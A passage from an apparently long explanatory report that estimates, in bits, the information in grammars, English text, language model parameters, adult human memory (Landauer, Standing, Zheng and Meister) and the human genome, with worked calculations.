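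One worked example uses a toy language with two sentences, "Mary smiled at John" and "Mary smiled at Mary". Its grammar has eight rules (a sentence is a noun phrase plus a verb phrase, a noun is "John" or "Mary", and so on), which take 27 symbols of 12 types to write out. A symbol that occurs f times takes log₂(27/f) bits each time, which comes to 86 bits for all of them. The grammar also includes 20 probabilities, one for each rule and each type of symbol, at 6.6 bits each, which brings it to 218 bits. The sentences then add very few bits, because the only choice left is which name to use. "Mary" has probability 3/4 and takes 0.4 bits, while "John" has probability 1/4 and takes 2 bits. The two sentences together take 3.2 bits, so the grammar and sentences total about 221 bits.

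This grammar also permits "John smiled at Mary", which nobody has said. A stricter grammar could require Mary as the subject and allow either name as the object. (The rest of this example is calculated here.) Its rules are 1.245 bits longer, because "Mary" now appears in them twice. The two sentences now take 1 bit each, or 2 bits instead of 3.245, which saves the same 1.245 bits, so the grammars tie. If the learner hears both sentences once more, the stricter grammar is ahead by 1.2 bits. The learner can favor it simply because John never appears as the subject, without being corrected or told that John doesn't smile.

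Both grammars take far more bits than a plain list of the two sentences, which takes 83 bits plus 2 bits to specify which sentence came when. The list is shorter because there is so little data, but it grows with every new sentence, so it won't stay shorter for long.

Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2010), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, made this kind of comparison on real speech. They took 21,671 sentences adults spoke around a child called Adam and replaced each word with its part of speech, which left 2,336 distinct patterns. Then they scored several grammars for simplicity and fit. Their scores are natural logarithms of probabilities, converted here to code lengths in bits and rounded to the nearest ten.

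| Grammar | Bits for the grammar | Bits for the patterns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of all 2,336 patterns | 97,540 | 26,140 | 123,680 |
| Any part of speech may follow any other | 370 | 57,860 | 58,230 |
| Best linear grammar, which builds sentences in one direction only | 3,010 | 37,070 | 40,080 |
| Best phrase-structure grammar, which nests phrases inside phrases | 2,260 | 37,670 | 39,930 |

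The phrase-structure grammar scores 146 bits better than the linear alternative, which makes it more than 10^43 times as probable. With only the 8 most common patterns, the list was best. With the 37 or 67 most common, the grammar that allows anything was best. The phrase-structure grammar became the best at 268 patterns and remained so as more were added.

The 2,260 bits measure the length of a working set of rules, while the estimate of 697 bits for syntax measures the information in the groupings of 111 sample sentences. An automated search for improvements shortened the phrase-structure grammar to about 1,600 bits and widened its lead to about 450 bits (calculated here). So the rules for talk around a small child take two or three times as many bits as the 697-bit estimate. Adult English must need more, because Perfors and colleagues dropped about a sixth of the sentences, mostly those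 with subordinate clauses, conjunctions or other complications, and gave the learner the part of speech of every word. But a grammar ten times as long would still be only 0.2 per cent of 12.5 million bits.

The win for phrase structure is less secure than its margin suggests. When Perfors and colleagues counted every repetition of a sentence, instead of counting each sentence pattern once, a linear grammar won. Phrase structure won again in a fuller model, in which speakers store common sentences such as "How's it going?" whole and repeat them. That assumption about how people talk seems reasonable, but the result depends on it.

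### The nativist reply

Robert Berwick and Chomsky have argued that much recent work of this kind misses the original point of the argument for innateness. Perfors and colleagues allow that this may be true and decline to debate Chomsky about his intentions. They claim only that a learner able to represent phrase structure, along with other kinds of structure, could discover from ordinary speech that English has phrase structure, without knowing so in advance.

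The learner is still given a good deal that the 2,260 bits don't include. It starts with a notation in which phrase-structure grammars are easy to write, and it never has to find the winning grammar, because the researchers wrote the candidates by hand. They deliberately left out search, and a nativist can fairly object that search is most of the problem.

The more general argument is about whether anyone could learn a language from correct examples alone. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that, under certain assumptions, a learner cannot. If she guesses a language that is too permissive, no correct sentence will ever contradict her. Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *'Ideal learning' of natural language*, reached a much more hopeful conclusion by changing the assumptions. Gold required success in the worst case, whereas their sentences come from the parent's own way of producing language, as *One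 Model for the Learning of Language* (2017) explains. Their ideal learner favours short descriptions. Solomonoff had already shown that such a learner's prediction errors add up to a finite total, even over an endless text. His bound on that total is proportional to the description length of whatever produces the text, so it allows more errors for a language that takes more bits to describe.

No computer can run that learner exactly, so *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2010) describes a procedure that a computer could run. After enough sentences, the procedure almost surely settles on exactly the probabilities that generate the language, and it contains no knowledge specific to language. The proof assumes that sentences are independent of one another, which is not true in real conversation, and it does not show how many sentences are enough.

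Nativists emphasize that gap. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) argues that Chater and Vitányi made the problem easier by limiting which streams of sentences the learner must cope with, and that even then learning is not feasible. It may be that the speech around a child contains enough bits to specify the grammar but no learner could extract them in a lifetime. The positive theorems don't rule this out, but they do refute the claim that learning from correct examples is impossible in principle, which much of the nativist case had relied on.

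### How much speech pays for a rule

Hsu and Chater's practical version of the method avoids searching through possible grammars by comparing only two, one with a given restriction and one without. For example, English speakers say "I'm gonna faint" but never "I'm gonna the store". A grammar without the restriction must use bits to encode whether the speaker contracts each "going to". A grammar with the restriction uses no bits for this when "going to" comes before a place, because it never contracts there. The restriction shortens the total description once the bits it saves exceed its own length.

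Suppose a grammatical restriction takes 150 bits to state and saves a tenth of a bit each time the construction occurs. The savings equal the 150 bits after 1,500 occurrences. A child who hears the construction 300 times a year would reach that number in five years, while one who hears it once a year would need 1,500 years (illustrative figures, calculated here).

Real constructions vary about that widely. Hsu and colleagues report results for 17 of them, with frequencies from a corpus of 385 million words of American English. Some restrictions would take a few years to learn and others longer than a human life. The restriction on "wanna" would take the longest. People say "Which team do you wanna beat?" but not "Which team do you wanna win?", and a learner relying only on the statistics of text would need 3,800 years to justify the rule.

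Hsu and colleagues say that these figures are relative. They assume that the child's grammar already has 100,000 symbols. With 200 symbols, all the times fall by about half, because picking out a symbol takes only 7.6 bits instead of 16.6 (calculated here), so the same rule becomes shorter. A time of 3,800 years would still be about 1,900 years, which is far too long for a child.

Nativists will take "wanna" as evidence for innate knowledge, but Hsu and Chater point out other ways children might learn the restriction. It might follow from a more general rule, so that many other sentences count as evidence for it. Children also have evidence that a corpus leaves out, such as a speaker's gaze, tone of voice and gestures. The calculation shows that text statistics are not enough to learn the rule as stated, but it doesn't show whether to change the evidence or the statement of the rule.

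Hsu and colleagues also tested whether adults make firmer judgements about rules that should be easier to learn. They asked 105 people online to rate a correct and an incorrect sentence for each of 17 constructions, and kept the ratings from the 97 native speakers. The preprint reports a correlation of 0.35 between predicted learnability and the strength of the judgements, with a p-value of 0.0045. These numbers are inconsistent, because with 17 constructions a correlation of 0.35 has a p-value of about 0.17, and a p-value of 0.0045 would need a correlation of about 0.65 (calculated here). The result is either quite good evidence or hardly any, depending on which number is wrong.

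### What bits per letter measure

In 1951 Shannon estimated the entropy of printed English by having people guess a text one letter at a time. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character would take 4.75 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 27. From the number of guesses people needed when they could see the preceding 100 letters, Shannon put the entropy between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Later researchers narrowed such bounds by asking people to bet on the next letter.

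Language models can play Shannon's guessing game over far longer stretches of text. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, ran four models on nine collections of English text, including web pages, encyclopaedia articles and poetry. At 100 characters of context, the models' results fall within Shannon's bounds. Shannon read his data as levelling off around there, but the models' bits per character keep falling slowly up to the longest contexts tested, about 10,000 characters. Poetry is harder to predict, and its bits per character do seem to level off.

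English takes about one bit per letter, perhaps less with a lot of context. Bits per letter measure the uncertainty that remains after a reader has used everything she knows, so multiplying them by the length of a text doesn't give the size of English. A record of coin tosses takes one bit per toss, though predicting it as well as possible requires no knowledge. A poem takes zero bits per letter for someone who knows it by heart, but she had to memorize the whole poem first. At one bit per character, a novel of 600,000 characters takes 600,000 bits, which specify the novel to a reader who already knows English.

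Comparing two compressors on the same text can reveal something about the size of a language. One starts with no model of the language and builds one as it goes, as ordinary compression programs do. The other already has a good model of English. Scheibner and colleagues mention this contrast and sensibly think the informed kind is the relevant one for the entropy of English. To estimate the size of English, we need the difference between the two compressed lengths. An ideal compressor that started with no model would need at most as many extra bits as it takes to write out the model of English, up to a small constant. Its extra bits would therefore be a lower bound on the length of that model. Real compressors are far from ideal and waste bits for other reasons too, so their extra bits don't establish such a bound.

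### How small a competent model can be

The combined size of a language model that writes good English and the software that runs it gives a more direct upper bound on the knowledge needed to write good English.

Most of the file consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers often store each one in 16 bits, but a trained model does not use all 16. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a parameter holds by training small models on random sequences. Each sequence was 64 symbols long, drawn from 2,048 equally likely symbols, so it contained exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits and had no pattern to learn. Any bits saved by encoding a sequence with the trained model therefore had to be stored in the parameters. As the training set grew, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training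 with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

At 3.6 bits each, 12.5 million bits would fit in about 3.5 million parameters (calculated here), which is a very small model. The doubled total that follows from correcting the formula for word meanings, 24.5 million bits, needs 6.8 million. It happens that one of the models Morris and colleagues trained has 6.86 million parameters, and it memorised 25.1 million bits of random data. (A caption gives that model's capacity as 23.9 MB, which has to mean megabits, since the whole model takes up less than 14 megabytes.)

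Morris and colleagues' 3.6 bits per parameter is a lower bound on capacity, because training may not find the best possible settings. They cite earlier work that arrived at around 2 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) follows their approach with a different family of models and gets about 0.8, also a lower bound. At 0.8 bits per parameter, the 12.5 million bits would need almost 16 million parameters. A firm upper limit on what a model stores has to be based on its file size.

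The best-known attempt to find the smallest competent model is *TinyStories* (2023), by Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li. They had larger models write many short stories using only words that a three- or four-year-old would understand, and trained small models on them. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters wrote fluent stories several paragraphs long, in nearly perfect grammar. Ten million parameters amount to 160 million bits at 16 bits each, or about 36 million at 3.6 bits each (calculated here). These figures are about 13 and 3 times the best guess of 12.5 million bits for an adult's English, though the models had only a small child's vocabulary. Both are loose upper bounds, consistent with the best guess but weak evidence for it.

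Ordinary models are much bigger. OLMo 2 1B, one of the four that Scheibner and colleagues tested, has about a billion parameters. It would hold 3.6 billion bits, nearly 300 times the estimate for English (calculated here). It was trained on 4 trillion tokens, or word fragments, so it also contains a great deal besides English.

Another approach is to limit the text a model is trained on. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers have competed since 2023 to train models that learn good syntax from a realistic amount of text. The main tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words, while current large models use trillions, and a recent addition covers several languages. The word limit also limits how much information the trained model can contain. Since computing adds no information, everything in the model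 came from the text, the training program and some random starting numbers, which a short program can generate. Ten million words are about 60 million characters with spaces, or 285 million bits at 4.75 bits per character (calculated here). A model trained on them can be described in at most that many bits plus the length of the training program, even if it has a billion parameters.

This too leaves plenty of room for 12.5 million bits. The challenge's main tests concern syntax, which takes a few thousand bits, so a high score is weak evidence about the other 99 per cent of a language.

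Morris and colleagues found that a language model trained on real text memorises individual passages until it reaches its capacity. It gets better at predicting text it has not seen only when the data exceed that capacity, presumably because it no longer has room to store passages one by one and has to use what they have in common. Phrase structure did better than the list of sentences for much the same reason, although these models were trained only to minimise prediction error.

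### Text and childhood as starting points

A language model's size and a child's 12.5 million bits are estimates of different quantities, because the model and the child start out differently and end up with different things.

A child learns language with ears, eyes, a body like the speaker's, and adults who point at the dog while saying "dog". The best guess of 12.5 million bits, or about 1.5 megabytes, takes these as given and counts only what she has to add. A text model has none of them. It has to learn that "crimson" and "scarlet" are alike from the words that appear around them, and it trains on at least ten thousand times as many words as the BabyLM tracks allow. It also learns spelling, punctuation and the contents of encyclopaedias, which the 1.5 megabytes exclude, but nothing about how English sounds. A text model's size is therefore not an upper bound on what a child learns, because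 the model may neither have nor need some of that knowledge.

The reasoner that knows only physics and mathematics is closer to the text model, since its input is strings of symbols. The file of a model that writes children's stories would give it a complete recipe for writing such stories, which it could follow without human senses. It probably could not work out from the recipe what it is like for the girl in the story to be hungry, though it might learn some of that from physics and biology if it had worked out enough of them.

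## Landauer's estimates of how much an adult remembers

Adults remember much besides language, including faces, routes, recipes and the plots of films. In *How Much Do People Remember?*, Landauer (1986) used several methods to estimate that a normal adult has learned from experience, and still remembers, around 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes. The 12.5 million bits for English would be a little over 1 per cent of that.

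This figure estimates functional memory content, the minimum a person must remember to get their test scores, so Landauer did not need to count neurons or synapses, the junctions between them. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes memory as a telephone line that runs from the past to the future. An engineer can work out how much a line carries by comparing what goes in with what comes out, without opening the cable, and Landauer did the same with people.

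Few others have tried to estimate how much people remember. Almost twenty years after Landauer's estimates, Cook, Levison and colleagues (2005) still described attempts to measure the capacity of long-term memory as limited and mainly computational.

### From test scores to bits per second

Landauer drew on experiments, some of them his own, in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. The experimenters tested them a few minutes to several days later, often with true/false or multiple-choice questions so that even a vague memory could help. Because people can guess some answers, the experimenters often gave the same test to a second group who had not studied the material. The difference between the two groups' scores shows how much the first group remembered, and dividing it by the study time gives a rate in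 bits per second.

A convenient way to test memory for text is to have people guess missing words. Suppose people who have never seen a passage guess a missing word correctly half the time, and people who read it yesterday guess correctly two-thirds of the time. The surprisal of the right word has fallen from 1 bit to 0.58 bits, so the readers have kept about 0.42 bits per word. If they read three words a second, they stored about 1.2 bits a second. These figures are illustrative and were calculated for this report.

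This calculation treats every word as a separate piece of information. But a reader who remembers only that the passage was about a shipwreck will do better on "captain", "reef" and "drowned". Adding up her gains word by word counts that one fact several times, so the true rate may be lower.

According to Merkle, Landauer found that people remembered very nearly 2 bits a second under all the experimental conditions, whether the material was visual, verbal or musical. Somebody who is awake for 16 hours a day has about 1.5 billion waking seconds in 70 years. At 2 bits a second she would remember 2.9 billion bits, or about 370 megabytes (calculated here), which fits the "few hundred megabytes" that Merkle gives. This assumes she learns all day at the rate of someone studying for a test, but most days include a good deal of routine activity. If she learned at that rate for only a third of her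 waking time, the total would be about 10^9 bits.

### Allowing for forgetting

Landauer also used measured rates of loss from long-term memory. The simplest model of this kind adds information at a constant rate r and loses a fixed fraction λ of the store each year, which makes the store after t years

M(t) = (r/λ) × (1 − e^(−λt))

Memory grows until people forget as much each year as they learn. This happens at r/λ bits, where r is the number of bits learned per year and λ is the fraction of memory lost per year. Learning two bits per waking second adds 42 million bits a year. If people lose 3 per cent of their memory each year, it approaches a limit of 1.4 billion bits and reaches 1.2 billion after 70 years. If they lose 10 per cent, the limit is 420 million bits, and they are close to it after 30 years (calculated here).

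Any steady loss between zero and about 13 per cent a year therefore leaves the total within a factor of about three of 10^9 bits. The estimate is robust to the rate of forgetting, but this also makes the agreement between the methods with and without forgetting less impressive, because both use the same inflow.

The real forgetting curve over decades is much harder to determine. Nickerson's *Short-Term Memory for Complex Meaningful Visual Configurations* found that people shown a long series of photographs still recognised 87 per cent of the repeated ones after seeing 200 others. Standing's *Learning 10,000 Pictures* (1973) found that people recognised pictures from up to four days earlier as well as those they had seen that day. Standing suspected that growing fatigue had made people learn the later pictures less well, which hid some forgetting. Neither experiment tested memory over years.

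The model also assumes that old and new memories fade equally fast. Almost certainly, a memory that has lasted ten years is much more likely to survive the next year than a memory of this morning's breakfast. If people lose most of what they learn in the first few weeks, a learning rate measured after minutes or days overstates how much reaches permanent memory, and later losses are smaller than the model assumes.

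### The store that a person's knowledge needs

Another of Landauer's methods estimates how much storage adults would need to hold what they evidently know, such as their vocabulary. It does not use a rate of learning, so it is a more independent check.

Vocabulary takes up far less than 10^9 bits. Spread over 40,000 words and idioms, 10^9 bits would allow 25,000 bits for each, about 80 times the 312 in the best guess for English (calculated here). Most of the remembered information would have to be facts about the world and the person's own life.

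One can roughly estimate how many bits a fact takes by treating it as a link between things the person already knows. Suppose an adult has 100,000 concepts, including every person and place she can think of. Picking out one takes 16.6 bits, so a fact that links three, such as "Anna married Tom", takes about 50. A store of 10^9 bits would then hold 20 million facts, or about one for every waking minute of 50 years (calculated here).

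Twenty million is far too many if we count only what people learn at school or from books. It is less implausible if we also count private facts, such as where they parked, what the doctor said and who sat next to whom at the wedding. But people could work out many of these facts from others, so those facts need no bits of their own. Stricter choices about what to count could probably lower the result by a factor of ten.

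Merkle thinks the estimate is probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Landauer aimed for that accuracy because it is enough for the questions he had in mind, such as whether the brain's unit of storage is a molecule, a synapse or a whole cell, and how much a robot would need to know to match a person.

### Pictures as random codes

A correct answer on a picture test does not show how much of the picture the viewer has stored, so Landauer imagines that the viewer gives each picture a random code of b bits and keeps a list of the codes. In the test, she sees an old picture next to a new one and chooses the one whose code is on the list.

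The old picture's code is always there. The new picture's code will be there by accident if it happens to equal one of the M codes she has stored, which has probability 1 − (1 − 2^−b)^M. When both codes are on the list she has to guess, and she is wrong half the time. So

error rate = ½ × [1 − (1 − 2^−b)^M]

Longer codes make accidental matches rarer, so the error rate tells us how long the codes must be.

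In the largest of these experiments, Standing showed five students 10,000 photographs for 5 seconds each, 2,000 a day for five days, and then tested them on 160 pairs. They made 27.2 mistakes on average, an error rate of 17 per cent. That rate means that 34 per cent of the new pictures had codes that matched a code on the list by accident. With 10,000 codes on the list, there must be about 24,000 possible codes for this to happen, and log₂ 24,000 is 14.6 bits.

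The table applies the same formula to other experiments that Standing ran or described, including a 1967 experiment by Shepard and a 1970 experiment that Standing ran with Conezio and Haber. The last two columns are this report's calculations.

| Material | Time per item | Correct | Bits per item | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 612 pictures (Shepard) | 6 s | 98% | 13.9 | 2.3 |
| 2,560 photographs (Standing, Conezio and Haber) | 5 or 10 s | 90% | 13.5 | 2.7 or 1.3 |
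| 1,000 photographs (Standing) | 5 s | 88.5% | 11.9 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 photographs (Standing) | 5 s | 83% | 14.6 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 words (Standing) | 5 s | 81% | 11.0 | 2.2 |
| 200 nonsense syllables (Standing) | 5 s | 62% | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| 200 pieces of music (Standing) | 12 s | 82.5% | 8.9 | 0.7 |

The rates for pictures and words are close to Landauer's 2 bits a second. The rate for music is about a third of that, but this may be an underestimate. Standing had to play each piece for 12 seconds before listeners reported a meaningful perception, and they may have stored it in less time.

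The estimates agree partly because the formula uses a logarithm. One of Standing's subjects, a gifted mathematician with almost no mental imagery, retained about 250 of 1,000 photographs, while the typical student retained 770. The formula gives 9.5 bits per picture for him and 11.9 for the typical student (calculated here). He retained about a third as many pictures, but his estimate is only 20 per cent lower, so it is not surprising that quite different materials give similar estimates.

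### Bits the picture test does not need

The formula gives the length of the codes for a viewer who keeps one code per picture in a list. But the test doesn't require her to remember when a picture appeared, so she could instead use a checklist with one yes-or-no entry for each of the 24,000 possible codes. Whenever she sees a picture, she ticks the entry for its code. In the test she chooses the picture whose entry is ticked, and she makes the same mistakes as she would with the list. The checklist takes 24,000 bits for 10,000 pictures, or 2.4 bits each, compared with 14.6 for the list (calculated here).

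Most of the difference comes from the order of the list, which also inflated the count for wordforms. This matters because functional memory content is supposed to be what people must have stored, and 2.4 bits per picture are enough for this test. That lowers the rate from 2.9 bits a second to about 0.5. Over 70 years of waking life, the lower rate would still come to 700 million bits (calculated here), so the order of magnitude holds, though the figure of 2 bits a second does not.

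### Harder tests find more

Other results from the same paper suggest that people store much more than the easy tests require. Standing showed four people sets of 100 photographs, each for 2 seconds. Two days later they had to find an old photograph among 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 shown one after another. Under the random-code model, 31 wrong pictures would give many more chances of an accidental match than one. But people found the old picture about as reliably among 32 as among 4, and made 5 mistakes in 64 trials.

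To do that well with random codes, they would need about 14 bits per picture, or 7 bits for every second of viewing. Subtracting the information in the order of the list leaves 9 bits per picture, or 4.5 a second (calculated here). With only 64 trials these figures are rough, but they are well above the 0.5 bits a second that the 10,000-picture test requires. It looks as if people stored most pictures in enough detail to pick them out from 31 others and failed to store a few at all, perhaps because they were blinking or bored. The random-code formula treats every mistake as the result of codes that are too short, so it understates the detail in the pictures people did store.

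Standing also asked people to write down the pictures they remembered. They described about 52 out of 200, using around six words for each, such as "Cliff with cliff dwellings". He found a 13 per cent chance that such a description would fit at least one picture in a fresh set of 200. A description therefore fits about one picture in 1,400 by chance, which is equivalent to a little over 10 bits (calculated here). This estimate is based on people's own words, so it does not depend on the random-code model.

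How much remembered detail a test can reveal depends on how similar the wrong answers are to the right one. A viewer needs to remember only the gist to tell a photograph of a dog with a pipe in its mouth from one of a crashed aeroplane, but she needs far more detail, which she may not have, to tell it from a photograph of the same dog taken a second later. Standing mentions a 1970 experiment in which Goldstein and Chance carefully constructed extremely confusable items, and says it is apparently the only clear case in the literature of truly poor picture memory.

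### What people remember and what they could remember

*Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988) responded to Landauer's estimates in *Cognitive Science*, the journal that had published them two years earlier. Landauer replied that he had estimated how much people remember, not their underlying capacities.

Many people have since quoted 10^9 bits as the size of human memory, so the distinction is worth keeping. An adult may hold 10^9 bits because no more will fit, or because she has not met much more that was worth keeping. Landauer's methods cannot tell these cases apart. Standing's experiments favour the idea that there is room to spare. As he showed people more pictures, the percentage they retained fell, but the number they retained kept rising. For ordinary photographs it followed

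log₁₀ M = 0.93 × log₁₀ S + 0.08

where S is the number shown and M the number retained. Ten times as many pictures therefore leave about 8.5 times as many in memory. With striking pictures people did better still, and Standing calculated that someone who saw a million of them would retain 731,400. He had tested striking pictures only up to 1,000, so this is an extrapolation by a factor of a thousand, and nobody should lean on it. But the measurements themselves show no sign of a ceiling.

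### Ceilings from the hardware

Merkle traces the old upper bound of 10^20 bits on memory, based on a lifetime's nerve impulses, to the mathematician John von Neumann. If 10^11 neurons each fired once a second for 70 years, they would produce about 2 × 10^20 impulses (this report's calculation). Treating the figure as an estimate of memory assumes that every impulse leaves a permanent record.

Counting synapses gives a more sensible upper limit. Merkle reports counts from 10^13 to 10^15, and earlier estimates assumed that each synapse could hold a few bits. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) use 10^14 synapses and 5 bits per synapse, citing Bartol et al. (2015) for the 5 bits. A synapse that holds 5 bits has about 32 distinguishable strengths. The product is 5 × 10^14 bits, or 62.5 terabytes, which Zheng and Meister round to 50.

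They call this an upper bound and a vast overestimate, because it assumes that any combination of synapse strengths would make a working brain. But it may be too low in one respect, because it includes the strength of each synapse but not which neurons the synapse joins. Picking one neuron out of 10^11 takes about 37 bits (calculated here), so if the brain also stores memories by making new connections, the upper bound could be several times higher.

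The upper limit is so far above Landauer's figure that neither correction matters much. The brain has 10^14 synapses, about 100,000 for each of the 10^9 bits that a person demonstrably remembers.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister also give a much lower upper limit on how much can get into memory. They collected measurements of how fast people take in information and act on it, and concluded that the rate is about 10 bits a second.

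One way to estimate how fast a person handles information is to count the different things they could have done in a given time, ignoring variations that make no difference to the task. For example, an expert typist copies 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. At about 1 bit per character of English, she handles about 10 bits a second. The estimate ignores how hard she strikes the keys, because that doesn't change the text.

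Puzzles and memory contests provide cleaner examples because the number of possibilities is exact. A Rubik's cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and a record-holder inspected one for about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. A shuffled pack of cards can be in about 2^226 orders, and another champion memorised one after looking at it for 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits a second. A third memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or 4.9 bits a second.

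Ten bits a second is a loose summary of these measurements. Zheng and Meister's table gives 39 bits a second for speech, 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. But they want to explain why behaviour is 100 million times slower than the senses, which take in about 10^9 bits a second, and a factor of four hardly affects a gap that large.

The count also depends on what a researcher treats as noise. Pressing a key harder doesn't change what a typist writes, but it changes how a pianist's music sounds. If those differences in touch count as information, a pianist may well exceed 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister consider only tasks with clear criteria for a correct solution, and acknowledge that this leaves out activities such as dancing, where the rate would be hard even to define.

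"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" supposes that someone takes in 10 bits a second, day and night, for 100 years and remembers all of it, which comes to 3 × 10^10 bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. The paper describes 10 bits a second as the rate of a card-memory champion, but the champion's actual rate was 17.7 bits a second, which would give about 7 gigabytes. Someone who took in 10 bits a second for 16 hours a day over 70 years, and remembered all of it, would have 1.5 × 10^10 bits, or 1.8 gigabytes (calculated here). That is 15 times Landauer's 10^9 bits, which is about what one would expect if people forget most of what they take in.

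Zheng and Meister answer several objections to such a low figure. Some people supposedly have photographic memories, but nobody with one has won the memory contests. The one scientific report, from 1970, describes a person who could combine two patterns of random dots seen on different days, which would require about 100 bits a second. Zheng and Meister doubt it because no supporting reports have appeared. Others object that they see a whole scene in rich detail at a glance. Zheng and Meister call this an illusion and suggest testing it by asking dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the table.

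The most important objection for memory is that the senses may change the brain without the person noticing. If so, the 10 bits a second of behaviour would not limit how much the brain stores. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment in which scientists raised kittens among vertical stripes. The stripes changed the wiring of the kittens' visual cortex, but the kittens had learned only that lines lie within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, which is log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Zheng and Meister argue that the statistics of natural scenes are nearly the same everywhere in the visual field, so the brain needs to learn them only once.

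This is a good reply for edges and colours. The estimate for speech sounds, about 750 bits from a lifetime of listening to English, also supports it. But in both calculations, the researcher decided in advance which few numbers the brain has to learn. A brain that doesn't already know which features matter has more to learn. Zheng and Meister concede that a way around the 10 bits is conceptually possible, but say nobody has proposed a convincing one.

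### Why the brain has so much more than it seems to use

A gap of five orders of magnitude needs some explanation, and several partial explanations are compatible.

Many synapses do not hold independent information. Zheng and Meister point out that the human retina has millions of neurons but only about 100 types, and that cells of one type connect in the same way across the whole visual field. A complete list of those synapses would be very long, but it could be compressed into a short description because the same pattern repeats thousands of times. Counting 5 bits for every synapse therefore counts the same information many times.

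Many synapses also have functions other than memory. A person needs the circuits for recognising a cup from any angle, whether or not she remembers any particular cup.

Merkle's explanation is that the brain stores the same thing many times over. Zheng and Meister disagree, at least about whole neurons. They find very little evidence that the brain keeps duplicate neurons in reserve, and note that a small stroke in the visual cortex can cause blindness in part of the visual field. They do allow that memories may be stored redundantly, and that learning rules may use synapses inefficiently because of biological limits.

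Landauer speculated that the excess is useful, and that people can retrieve facts so flexibly and creatively because their hardware greatly exceeds what storage alone requires. His earlier paper, *Memory Without Organization* (Landauer, 1975), describes a memory in which spare room might help in this way. Items are stored in a three-dimensional space, wherever the person happens to be storing things at the time, regardless of their content. A search for an item spreads out in all directions like a growing sphere. If the memory held 1,000 scattered copies of an item instead of one, the nearest copy would be about ten times closer and the search about ten times shorter (calculated here). Enough copies could therefore make up for the lack of organization, but they would take up much more space.

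Artificial networks can store the same amount with far fewer connections. At the 3.6 bits per parameter measured in small language models, 10^9 bits would fit in 280 million parameters, and the brain has about 360,000 times as many synapses (calculated here). But those models were trained on random data until they could hold no more, whereas the brain may be using very little of its capacity.

In 1988 Merkle concluded from the small figure that people could build a device with human abilities using little more hardware than they already had, if they knew how to organise it. That doesn't follow from Landauer's estimates, which are rough measures of how much a person must have stored to pass certain tests. A machine also needs hardware to find the right item and use it.

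### Skills and perceptual habits

Landauer's estimate leaves out some of what people learn, such as how to ride a bicycle, which is Merkle's example. Tests like Landauer's would miss this skill because a rider can't express it as answers to true/false questions. Measuring it in bits would require a set of possible ways of riding and some idea of which ones a beginner starts with, and there is no agreed set.

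Such learning can last for decades. One man trained for about 70 sessions to pick out target objects in crowded displays. When he returned to the task 22 years later, he still had much of the speed he had gained, and was markedly faster with the old objects than with new ones of the same structure. A test of how well he could describe the objects could easily have missed this.

The rate of 10 bits a second limits how much a person can learn through deliberate practice. A violinist who practises for 10,000 hours could acquire at most 360 million bits at that rate (calculated here), or about a third of Landauer's total. The real amount must be far smaller, because practice is largely repetition. Doubling Landauer's estimate would take about three such skills, all learned at the maximum rate.

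Recognizing faces is a perceptual skill whose information content we can estimate more directly. It takes 33 bits to tell one face from those of 8 billion other people. An adult who knew 5,000 faces would need about 165,000 bits (calculated here), much less than she needs for her vocabulary. This assumes that she already has a good general way of seeing faces, in which every face is a point in a space whose dimensions she knows. The estimate for word meanings rests on the same assumption. A child may get part of that space from her genes and part from looking at people for years. A machine that had learned only from technical data would have to get all of it from somewhere else, and none of Landauer's tests measures how large the space is.

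## How much the genome can hold

Some of what makes people human is in place before they learn anything, and most of that must come through the genome. The human genome is a string of about 3.1 billion chemical letters, each an A, C, G or T. Specifying one of four letters takes 2 bits, so the whole string takes at most about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. A person inherits one copy from each parent, but the copies are nearly identical, so the second adds little.

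This is about six times Landauer's figure for what an adult remembers and 500 times the best guess for English. But it is the most the genome could hold, and much of the genome could probably change without affecting the person. Published estimates of the functional share run from under 5 per cent to 80 per cent, mostly because biologists mean different things by "functional". Only some of those meanings have much to do with information.

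### Biochemical activity and evolutionary constraint

The 80 per cent comes from ENCODE (the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements), a research consortium that published maps of biochemical activity along the genome in 2012. *Genomic and Epigenomic Insights into Nutrition and Brain Disorders*, a review of brain research, reports that ENCODE analysed 1,640 data sets from 147 types of cell. The consortium found that most of the genome takes part in at least one event involving RNA or the packaging of DNA, in at least one type of cell.

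ENCODE's estimate counts DNA as functional on weak evidence. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, object that the total depends on the choice of experiments and statistical cutoff. They also doubt that a stretch of DNA has a function merely because cells copy it into RNA. ENCODE's working definition, given in the later paper *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes*, requires the activity to have a mechanistic role in regulating genes or the genome. But an assay that detects activity does not show what would happen if the activity stopped.

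Evolution provides a test of whether a letter matters. If changing a letter harms the people who carry the change, they leave fewer descendants and the change tends to disappear. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) describes the result as a strong survivorship bias. Letters that matter stay the same in species that separated tens of millions of years ago, while mutations accumulate in the rest. Biologists call a sequence constrained when it has changed less than expected by chance.

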